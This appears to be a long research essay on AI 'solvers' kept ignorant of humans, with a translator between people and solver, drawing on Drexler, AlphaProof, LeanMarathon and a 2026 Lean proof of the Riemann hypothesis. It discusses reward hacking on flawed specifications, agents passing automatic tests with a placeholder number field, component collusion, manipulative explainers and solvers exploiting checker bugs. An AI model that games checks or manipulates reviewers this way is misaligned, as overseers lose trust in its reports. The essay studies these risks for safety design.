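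One remedy is to check definitions with test lemmas, which are simple facts that should be true if a definition is right. An example is that x + 1 has only odd coefficients, which would have been false under the faulty definition of odd coefficients. Tests and similar supporting statements make up more than a third of the library. For the OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of its sequence before it could attempt the conjecture. A human-blind solver could do this work, but it would need to get the expected terms from an outside source, in this case the OEIS.

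Test lemmas would not have caught the trouble with problem 741. The library includes a proof that the even numbers have density 1/2, but this is true for natural, upper and lower density, so the test does not distinguish them. Somebody has to think of a set that does, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1. A solver could search for such a set if people gave it two candidate definitions, but people would still have to say which answer they wanted.

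A solver is even better suited to testing the specification itself. Before anyone relies on a specification, the solver can try to prove it, disprove it, show that no input satisfies the precondition, or show that an empty answer is acceptable. These tests would expose Green's sets at N = 1, the empty list of common elements and the contract that covers no inputs. The solver needs no knowledge of people to run them, or to report which conditions a proof never used. Such a report would have drawn attention to the unintended condition in problem 124.

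An easy result is only a warning that the statement may be unfaithful. The 1997 version of problem 124 was easy and also matched what Erdős had written. An unfaithful statement can also be as hard as the intended one, as half of those in the audit were, and then these attacks don't detect it. If the solver is trained with a reward for every accepted proof, it can earn rewards easily from flawed statements and gets nothing for reporting the flaws. It would be safer to run the attacks as a separate task that rewards finding flaws.

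Another approach is to have two people formalize the same request independently and compare the results. A human-blind solver couldn't write either version from English, but it could try to prove them equivalent. This often fails even when the two versions mean the same thing. Nair and colleagues compared a model's specifications with the benchmarks' references, and their automatic search proved equivalence in no more than about 2% of cases under any of the four set-ups they tested. In one example, the task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. One specification required a strictly increasing list with the same members as the original. The reference described the same result as an ordered rearrangement of the original without its duplicates, and the search could not prove the two equivalent. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't establish that two specifications differ.

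As with TiCoder's tests, it is more useful to show people an example where the two versions disagree. For the triangle, the solver could produce a base of 2, a height of 3 and an area of 999, which only one version accepts.

Two translations will share a mistake that was already in the source text. Of the 291 corrected errors, 39 (13%) came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source. Careful translators would all have turned the 1997 text of problem 124 into the easier question. Translators are also likely to share habits, such as forgetting that Lean's whole numbers include 0.

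To settle the remaining cases, people have to compare the problem solved with the one the author intended. When AlphaProof Nexus worked on another of Green's problems, about whether two families of functions coincide, it first solved a version in which the functions take real values. Green told the researchers that he had meant complex values, which proof search could not have revealed. They then found a likely counterexample by numerical search and formalized it, and the system proved that it worked.

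Expert reviewers have to stand in when the author is unavailable. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library, yet 291 errors needed correction, and the audit found 14 in a sample of 100. The experiments with the capture-the-flag game also suggested that reviewers tend to approve specifications they have not fully understood. Language models now help with the library's reviews by comparing each formal statement with its source text. This requires reading English and having a good idea of what mathematicians usually mean, so a human-blind solver could not do it.

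Review works best on statements that were public before anyone had a solution. When Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, the formal statement was already in the library. Others could check a formal proof against it, and nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the answer. OpenAI likewise used the library's existing statement, with only minor technical changes, for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Famous conjectures attract such scrutiny without anyone having to arrange it, but a one-off specification for a village pump does not.

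For the pump, the solver could show what the specification leaves open by listing, along with the cheapest design, the properties that vary most among designs costing almost the same. If one pump lasts a month and another, for two dollars more, lasts ten years, the engineer would see that the specification should have said how long the pump must last. But thousands of other properties also vary, such as the number of threads on each bolt, and the solver has no way to tell which ones matter to the clinic.

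## Putting a translator between people and the solver

A human-blind solver can't tell which properties of a pump matter to a clinic, but an AI that has read a lot about clinics often could. A designer might therefore use two systems. The translator would talk with the nurse, turn the request into a formal task, and later put the solver's answer into a form the nurse can read. The solver would receive the formal task but not the conversation.

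### An engineering team of specialists

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives the most detailed early design of this kind. Drexler wanted a way to use superhuman AI safely before anyone had learned to control it in general. He distinguishes knowing things from being able to learn them. An infant, for example, can learn any language but knows none. Developers could have an advanced AI write the shortest program that still learns as well as the AI itself (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). To stay short, this program would leave out vocabulary, history and plans for acting on the outside world. Developers would then teach each copy one specialty, using material they had checked, and connect the specialists.

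In the engineering version, a request passes through these steps:

1. A "chat-and-sketch bot" talks with the user in words and drawings. It knows the user's language and the terms of one engineering field, and it produces annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria.
2. A specification generator turns these into a formal description of the task in almost purely physical terms.
3. Design generators propose designs, sometimes starting from a catalogue of earlier ones.
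4. Design evaluators score the proposals against the physical constraints and performance criteria, with the help of simulations.
5. An explainer turns the physical description of the result into a form that the bot can present to the user.

The explainer also reports requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet, so the user can revise them. When a design is new and performs well, a curator adds it to the catalogue in a compact standard form. The system can therefore accumulate engineering knowledge without storing conversations.

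For the nurse's pump, the bot might ask how deep the water is and sketch two kinds of handle. If the design side found that no pump could meet the limits on both flow and handle force, the explainer would report the conflict, and the bot could ask how much water the clinic uses in a day, as the human engineer did. A translator restores this conversation, which a purely formal interface removes, while the design generators never receive the word "clinic".

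In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) keeps this division of labour but gives the interface two levels. The first converts speech, sketches and gestures into informal concepts, and the second converts those concepts into technical specifications. He notes that people already organise large design projects in the same general way.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system for competition mathematics, has a similar design. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* (2024) describes its two networks, a formalizer that translates problems from ordinary language into Lean and a solver that looks for proofs. The formalizer is a version of Google's general language model, Gemini. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it turned about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements for training the solver.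 For hard problems, AlphaProof also trains for a while only on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

Here the translator mainly supplied practice material. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) likewise describes AlphaProof's autoformalization as a way to generate training data. Mistranslations do little harm in that role, because a mistranslated problem can still be used for practice and Lean can check a proof of it.

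A mistranslation matters much more when somebody wants the answer. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Jiang and colleagues report that experts translated the problems into formal language for both systems. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* objects that this let AlphaProof avoid the difficulty of translation, and that AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The olympiad score therefore measures the solver alone, not the accuracy of the whole process from an English problem to a proof. The solver was also not fully human-blind, since it began as a pre-trained language model.

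### Planners and logic solvers

In 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues tested the whole chain with a system called LLM+P, which combines GPT-4 with a classical planner. The planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It needs a formal description of both and has no model of humans. GPT-4 translated problems from English into the planner's language and translated the resulting plans back. On block-stacking puzzles, GPT-4 found a correct plan about 20% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the planner. However, GPT-4 needed a worked example to copy, and people had already written the formal description of the possible actions. The combination also failed on most problems in some other kinds of puzzle.

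In the same year, Liangming Pan and colleagues tested a similar system, Logic-LM, on logic puzzles. A language model wrote each puzzle as formulas, a logic solver worked out the answer, and the model used the solver's error messages to correct its formulas. Across five sets of problems, accuracy was on average about 39% higher, in relative terms, than when the model answered directly, and about 18% higher than when it reasoned step by step in words.

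These results show that a language model and a completely human-blind solver can do better together than the language model alone. But the language models of 2023 were poor at planning and logic, so a solver could help a lot. The puzzles also included nearly all the relevant information, whereas the nurse's request leaves most of it out.

### LeanMarathon

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of translating whole research papers into Lean among four kinds of agent. The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a Lean file that states every lemma but leaves the proofs blank. The Target-Reviewer checks that the main theorems are the intended ones, and may not edit anything. Each Worker then proves one lemma and can change only a small part of the file around it. The Refiner repairs statements that turn out to be wrong. The agents communicate only through the file and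 a log of reported problems and proposed changes, and a program tests every change before accepting it.

All four agents run on GPT-5.5, a general language model, so none of them is human-blind. The system is still a useful test of dividing work by access to information, because only the Blueprinter and the Refiner can see the paper's own proofs. It proved all seven target theorems from two papers, and their supporting lemmas, for about $1,070 in computing. Aristotle, the commercial prover that settled a version of Erdős problem 124, received the same papers and finished neither. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much dividing the work helped.

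In an earlier version of LeanMarathon, the Refiner couldn't see the original proof. When a lemma proved false, it couldn't tell whether the translation or the paper was wrong, and it invented mathematics that wasn't in the paper. After about twelve days, that version had proved none of its four target theorems. The new version finished the same paper in about three days. Zhang and colleagues had also changed a rule that let Workers give up on proofs they estimated would be too long, so the Refiner's lack of access may not explain the whole failure. Still, the failure is a good reason to send faulty tasks back to something that can see the original request. A human-blind solver that tried to repair a bad pump specification by itself would have the same problem as the earlier Refiner.

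### The safety argument

The argument for splitting the system is that the worst outcomes need both great technical ability and a good model of people, so no single component should have both. It depends on four premises:

- The solver stays human-blind.
- The translator is too weak, or too well understood, to be dangerous.
- The link between them carries only the content of the task.
- People can check the translation.

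#### Keeping the solver human-blind

Drexler argues that some knowledge can't be guessed. A system that had never encountered a human language could not work out the vocabulary of English, because that vocabulary is an accident of history. However intelligent the system was, it could not predict whether it would encounter English, Chinese or Klingon. By the same reasoning, a solver with perfect knowledge of mechanics could not deduce what nurses are like.

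This argument is strong when the solver receives only pure mathematics, but weaker when it receives pump specifications, which contain limits on force and reach. Drexler accepts that tasks in some fields carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge. Part of his remedy is to reset the solver to the same starting state before each task.

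A more immediate weakness is that the strongest systems of this kind don't have human-blind solvers. The planners of 2023 were human-blind but could handle only problems with a short list of possible actions. AlphaProof's solver and LeanMarathon's Workers are far more capable, but both came from language models.

#### A harmless translator

A translator weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. To write the pump specification, it has to predict what the nurse would want if someone mentioned lead, queues or the dry season. That takes a good model of people, and a system with such a model can manipulate them without knowing any engineering.

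A well-understood translator is easier to justify. Designers could use a general chatbot that many people already talk to, so that its habits are familiar. The chatbot could try to manipulate its users, but it could do that without the solver too. Splitting the work between the chatbot and the solver adds access to designs that the chatbot could not have produced by itself.

The solver would be a poor safeguard against misuse of that access, because the human-blindness that prevents it from manipulating people also prevents it from recognising a harmful request. A human chemist would refuse an order for a gas that stops people breathing, but a human-blind solver would receive a specification for a molecule that binds to a certain protein and would not know what that protein does in the human body.

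The explainer needs particular care, because people act on what it tells them. Drexler suggests a way to remove one reason for it to mislead them. Write a for a piece of advice, A for the event that the client accepts it, and V for the value of what follows. If rejected advice is worth nothing, an adviser that aims at good results will maximise

$$P(A \mid a)\; E[V \mid A, a]$$

and can raise its score by making acceptance more likely. Suppose a pump is worth 10 points to a clinic. An honest description, which mentions the yearly repairs, persuades half of all clinics and scores 5. A description that hides the repairs persuades nine in ten and scores 9. Drexler would have the adviser maximise only the second factor, the value of the advice if the client follows it. Both descriptions then score 10, so there is nothing to gain by hiding the repairs.

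Mentioning them also brings no reward, so honesty has to be rewarded separately. Drexler expects that if customers choose between competing advisers, the market will favour appealing advice over good advice, however carefully one developer designs the objective.

#### A narrow link

A theorem of information theory gives some support to the idea that the link can be narrow. Write X for a fact about the nurse, M for the nurse's message and T for the formal task. If the translator has no other information about the nurse, then

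$$I(X;T) \le I(X;M)$$

The task can't reveal more about the nurse than the message did, and it should reveal much less, because a competent translator has no reason to pass on the politeness or the word "our".

The inequality doesn't cover facts about people in general, because the translator already has many of them. The nurse's sentence left out roughly 120 bits, and the translator would have to supply at least some of them from its information about human bodies and habits. It would pass these straight to the solver as bare numbers, such as a maximum handle height, without the reasons behind them.

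Designers have good reasons to let more information through the link. LeanMarathon keeps a prose explanation next to each formal lemma, and the Workers see both. The explanations keep the file readable and help the agents notice when a formal statement has drifted from its purpose. Workers for a human-blind system would have to do without these explanations. Two cooperating models might also pass each other information that nobody intended them to share.

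#### Checking the translation

Unfaithful translations are common even when experts write them, so the user needs some way to catch them. The translator can describe the formal task in plain language and ask the nurse to confirm it, but if one model writes both the task and the description, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, if the model doesn't account for the dry season when it writes the task, its description won't mention the dry season either.

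LeanMarathon uses a separate reviewer for this reason. The Target-Reviewer compares the official wording of each theorem with the version in the file and with the Lean statement, and the Workers start only when it finds no mismatch. This check depends on an official wording that people have already settled, and nobody has written one for the clinic's pump.

Automatic checks are easier to satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues tried LeanMarathon on OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points, the proof needed advanced number theory that Lean's library lacked. The rules forbade the agents to assume it, so they represented a number field, a central object of the theory, by a dummy record with placeholder values. The file passed every automatic test but proved nothing real. The fake was discovered only because the run got stuck on later steps in the geometry, which needed properties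 the dummy record lacked. A fault in the pump specification might go unnoticed until the village is using the pump.

### How much the translator has to understand

If a translator has to understand a problem as well as the solver does, there is little point in having a separate solver. Some of LeanMarathon's results support this worry, because much of the translation was original mathematical work. For one theorem, the paper's proof took about 62 lines of prose and no intermediate lemmas, while the Lean version needed roughly 84 lemmas and theorems. A step described as a routine calculation became about 14 lemmas, and the phrase "an induction gives" became a construction with 22 parts. In the other paper, a Worker found a gap in the published argument, which the Refiner repaired.

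However, LeanMarathon translates proofs, while a translator that only sets tasks has to translate just the question, which can be far shorter than its answer. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean, but its proof filled more than a hundred printed pages. Stating a mathematical task therefore usually takes much less skill than solving it, provided that the library already defines the terms in the statement.

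Engineering design offers less of this advantage. If the translator doesn't know that a wider pipe would halve the maintenance, it can't ask the nurse whether a wider pipe would be worth the money. Drexler's explainer can pass such facts back from the design side, but somebody still has to judge which ones the nurse would care about. Translating the answer can be even harder, because the explainer has to understand an unfamiliar design well enough to describe it to a mechanic.

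Drexler replies to a related complaint, that a system with so many parts is needlessly complicated. He argues that any single AI that designs things through conversation would have to do the same jobs internally: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." This is a fair answer about complexity, but it doesn't show that the jobs need different amounts of knowledge, a difference that would let the translator stay weak.

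### A human model in the system as a whole

Kumar and Garrabrant would not count the split system as avoiding human models, because their condition rules out a translator that models people. The clinic would have to rely on human specialists to meet that condition.

Whether relaxing the condition is reasonable depends on which of their reasons for it still apply after the split. One reason is that people can judge a design more independently if nothing has shaped it to please them. The split preserves this benefit if the engineer examines the design itself or tests it in a simulation. It preserves much less of the benefit if the engineer only reads the explainer's account, because the explainer can draw on information about what engineers like to read.

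Their argument from bugs holds only in part. A flipped sign is a real possibility. In 2019, OpenAI was training a language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it soon produced only sexually explicit text, which the raters had been told to score lowest. A solver with such a bug would design a terrible pump, but a translator with the same bug might specify the pump the nurse would least want, and a sound solver would then design that pump well.

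Splitting the system into a solver and a translator helps a good deal with Garrabrant's later worry about inspection, because inspectors could treat any evidence that the solver is modeling people as a warning sign. They would still have to distinguish helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones in the translator, but the translator need not be superhuman at engineering.

#### Critics, and knowledge without goals

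Drexler answers the fear that the parts would collude against their users by arguing that such collusion is fragile. It gets harder as the systems become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge and roles. It is also harder if a single defector can expose it, and if each system makes one decision without memory of earlier ones. He would therefore have several different systems propose answers and several others criticise them.

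Using just one translator and one solver meets few of these conditions, because there are only two systems and one of them handles all communication with people. Designers could add translators from other developers and compare their specifications. If three critics each had a 70% chance of catching a misleading specification, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 97% of the time. If all three had the same blind spots, the chance would stay at 70%. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between.

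By 2019, Drexler had also come to rely less on keeping knowledge out of AI systems. His example is machine translation. A program that translates any text well needs to know about sport, politics and human motives, but it only turns one string of words into another. He concludes that an AI can know a great deal about the world and still stick to a limited task. He even proposes giving design systems models of what people approve and disapprove of so that they don't overlook ordinary concerns, and such a model might have flagged the lead in the pump.

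The example is good evidence that broad knowledge does not by itself give a system aims of its own. It is less reassuring about a translator that holds a conversation. A program that turns French into English doesn't affect what the author wanted to write, but the chat-and-sketch bot's questions and drawings influence what the nurse asks for.

#### Safe parts in a risky whole

Drexler himself makes the most important reservation, which is that his techniques cannot ensure safety on their own, because people could combine specialised systems into a whole with practically unlimited abilities. He points out that reasoning about means and ends forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning. For example, one system might negotiate with suppliers, another design factories and a third schedule deliveries. None of them could run a company alone, but together they perhaps could, even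 though their builders might never have decided to create such an AI. He concludes only that his methods, used carefully, could widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

### When one model does everything

In the 2023 experiments, the language model translated and the solver did the reasoning, because the language model couldn't reason well enough. Mathematicians now often work in the opposite order. Both papers that LeanMarathon formalized began with general models. A system built on Gemini had solved Erdős problem 1051 on its own, and output from GPT-5.4 Pro had suggested the method for problem 1196. The models worked in ordinary mathematical language, and LeanMarathon translated the papers into Lean afterwards to check them.

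The check was badly needed at the time. Zhang and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reviewed 200 candidate solutions from the wider project that solved problem 1051 and found only 6.5% meaningfully correct. General models have since become much more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score indicates, but some systems still use specialised solvers. In AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, agents edit the outline of a proof and call AlphaProof for particular steps.

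In mathematics, therefore, a developer no longer needs a separate solver to get good results, so the case for one has to rest on safety. That case is weak if the translator is a model like GPT-6 Astra, which could probably solve the problem without help. The translator would then have both a model of humans and great technical ability, the combination the split was supposed to prevent. The split offers real protection only if the solver is far better at the technical work than the translator is.

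General models might help to build such a solver. AlphaProof's formalizer, a language model, produced tens of millions of formal practice problems. A developer could train a new network on problems like these, with Lean as the only grader, and never show it any English. The problems would still reflect which mathematics people find interesting, but the network would learn much less about people from them than a language model learns from ordinary text. AlphaProof's network was not trained this way, so its results don't show how well a network without pre-training on text would do.

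Protein design comes closer to the arrangement the safety argument depends on, because the specialised models do something a general model can't easily do by itself. But when Claude acted as the translator in experiments by Lee and colleagues, it helped only one design model, Prompteina, which contains a general language model.

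## Answers that can be checked but not understood

If a solver learned mathematics with Lean as its only grader, its training would not favor proofs that people can follow. Lean accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, so a tangled proof gets the same reward as a clear one. People who used such a solver could end up with many answers they knew were correct but could not explain.

An answer is checkable if a mechanical test can determine whether it is correct. It is legible if a suitably trained person can follow it and explain it. Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes is both, since students can follow it and Lean can verify it. A clear argument that a clinic should choose a hand pump over an electric one is legible, but no program can decide whether it is right. In mathematics, too, a readable argument can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is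 checked in Lean* (2026) that a sign error invalidated three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code.

The opposite case, a checkable answer that nobody can read, is older than language models. Pythagorean triples are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, with 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. It can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours proves the first half, and a short program can check it in seconds. Proving the second half means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The computer split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days, producing a 200-terabyte proof. Other programs have checked it, and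 anybody can learn how the method works, but the proof doesn't show why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

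The statement, by contrast, fits on one line. Slightly rearranged, the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, is:

`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2`

The statement covers every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. All of these zeros must have real part 1/2, except the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is a precaution. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the library assigns an arbitrary number there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement and the theory behind it more than a year before the proof.

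The day after the release, Lean's users certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four tests that Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the library's statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

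Certification therefore established that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that the formal statement was the right one. Checking the statement is not always so easy. Buzzard describes another recent Lean proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out one of the groups, because the theorem would then be false, but it is no evidence against a definition so broad that it includes groups that don't belong.

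#### What readers learned

Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and these no longer need the assumption. But they learned much less about why it is true. In a short statement, Alpöge described the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous result in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. He added that a written version would be routine to produce, but huge and unreadable. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying a few days later that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

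At first, readers could not tell how original the proof was. Alpöge and the Lean community both refer to its new ideas, but Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, suggests that it needed no new kind of mathematics and compares it to a chess computer's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician, however, and generated the analysis automatically.

The mathematician Terence Tao treats legibility as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about one set of fluid equations was readable. A proof about another was technically readable and had a clear strategy, but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

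Part of the trouble was that the proof was longer than it needed to be. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the effort to shorten it, reports Buzzard's remark that the model had in places taken long, useless detours. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is over 99% shorter than the original but less readable than the longer edition, so shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier to read.

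Explaining the rest is slower. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the outline but still depend on Lean for the most difficult part. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expected the journey to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The update refers to both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and so far the proof has supplied only correctness.

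However, one comparison favours AI. Torres reports that on November 20, the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which was written without AI. Another expert had already spent months studying the draft. People using AI models took about eight hours to find problems in it and tell Vakil.

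### What people have to trust

Nobody has read all 17 million lines, so belief in the original proof depends on software, which can have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* how a user could appear to prove the theorem in a few lines. The bug involved a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean can work out the function's result by following its logical definition or by running a faster, compiled version. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the entire original. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

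Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, was not at fault. It relies on compiled code only if the proof adds an extra axiom, and Lean lists that axiom when a user asks what the proof depends on. Rubinstein's checks showed that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this bug could not have helped them pass Lean's check.

A bug two months earlier was more serious. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof too, because of an unrelated bug.

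Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and Nanoda had missed this one too. De Moura, who created Lean, replied that getting the disproof past both Lean and Nanoda took two separate bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

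De Moura's reply is a good reason to keep using several checkers, but they protect less well against a solver rewarded for every accepted proof than against accidental errors. If each of two checkers missed one accidentally faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. A rewarded solver will tend to find the rare faulty proofs that pass both. It can do this without a model of people, because the bugs are in the software.

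Lean's developers have responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against faults in Lean's own compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

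Users must still trust the hardware and the consistency of set theory, which, as Kurt Gödel showed, set theory can't prove. But a longer proof doesn't require more trust, as it does when people check proofs by reading them.

### Designs that pass their tests

Engineers have had designs they could test but not fully explain for decades. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. A program made random changes to a population of designs, tested each on the real chip, and bred from the best. After several thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its parts had no connection to the output, yet it worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He and a colleague later explained much, but not all, of how it worked.

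Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used AI to design components for wireless chips. The shapes look random, and some perform better than conventional designs. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. Some of the system's designs don't work, and the engineers have to weed these out.

An unreadable design is a bigger problem than an unreadable proof. A proved theorem holds in every case its statement covers, so a reader who can't understand the proof can rely on it just as much. Tests of a design cover only the conditions that somebody tried. Thompson's circuit evolved in one corner of one chip at room temperature, and it became less reliable elsewhere on the chip or at much higher or lower temperatures. If the clinic's engineer knows why a pump's valve works, she can predict how it will behave in sandy water without having to repeat the tests it passed in clean water.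 The mechanic who repairs the pump also needs to understand it.

### What a proof is for

Philosophers have argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey such a proof, and that accepting it made mathematics partly an experimental science. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check proofs, not what makes something a proof. On Teller's view, mathematicians who use Lean have found a better way to check proofs without changing what a proof is.

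*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) is closer to Tymoczko. It distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which supplies ideas that people can grasp, share and use. A proof used to be both, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. AI can produce the first kind without the second. De Toffoli and Duede grant that a Lean proof secures certainty, but call the result an answer and not a solution. Their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* adds that a proof lets you believe a theorem without relying on anybody's testimony, because in principle you can check it all yourself.

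This last point is weak as an argument that mathematicians don't know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians constantly use results they have to take on trust from specialists. Anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the Lean check, whereas most mathematicians can't check a long proof outside their own field. They still have to trust the checkers, but several independent checkers are at least as reliable as a couple of referees.

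De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive on the other purposes of proofs. In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a computer that could instantly tell whether any conjecture was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because the methods mathematicians invent while looking for proofs are worth more to them than the verdicts. Tao (2026) made a similar point about the Navier–Stokes problem a few days before OpenAI announced its solution. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Engineers and forecasters already know in practice how well those equations work, so the answer would hardly change weather prediction. The problem was valuable as a source of further advances, and Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil that value.

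Other mathematicians care more about certainty. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, and formalizing that proof took about 20 years of human work. Understanding without certainty can also cause trouble. De Toffoli and Duede recall the criticism that William Thurston risked blocking other people's progress by presenting a major insight in geometry with incomplete proofs.

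How much legibility matters to a user of a domain-restricted AI depends on the user's purpose. An operator who wants to know that a password program has no flaw needs only the verdict. A researcher looking for the right concepts, like the MIRI researchers in the dialogue about the provability oracle, would get almost nothing from a verdict alone. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", as they have long done for proofs of open problems.

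### Explanations need a reader

Alpöge knew what would astonish his fellow mathematicians, so his announcement mentions that, for a sum over primes up to X, Claude had suggested a chain of √X steps called theta lifts. A number theorist would be astonished because such chains are normally very short, but the nurse would learn nothing from this detail.

Good explanations generally depend on knowledge of the reader. They leave out what the reader already knows, slow down where the reader is likely to go wrong, and use familiar comparisons. Unless a separate model writes the explanations, the solver needs a model of its readers, so making its answers legible conflicts with keeping it human-blind.

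The best argument for staying human-blind anyway is that it makes a good-looking answer stronger evidence of a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders aren't sure that it is safe, so they first run it on made-up cities. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting material. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had no human model, because it would have had little idea how to make a bad design look good. They compare this to a school test, which is a worse measure of what students know about the subject if they prepared by studying past tests, because their marks then partly reflect skill at taking tests. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, that case lacks an independent audit.

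Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Approval by the reviewers changes the odds that a design is good as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose that one design in ten is good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI has no model of humans, perhaps 10% of its bad designs are approved because they happen to look good. Approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good. If the AI models what reviewers like and 60% of its bad designs are approved, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and an approved design has a 14% chance of being good.

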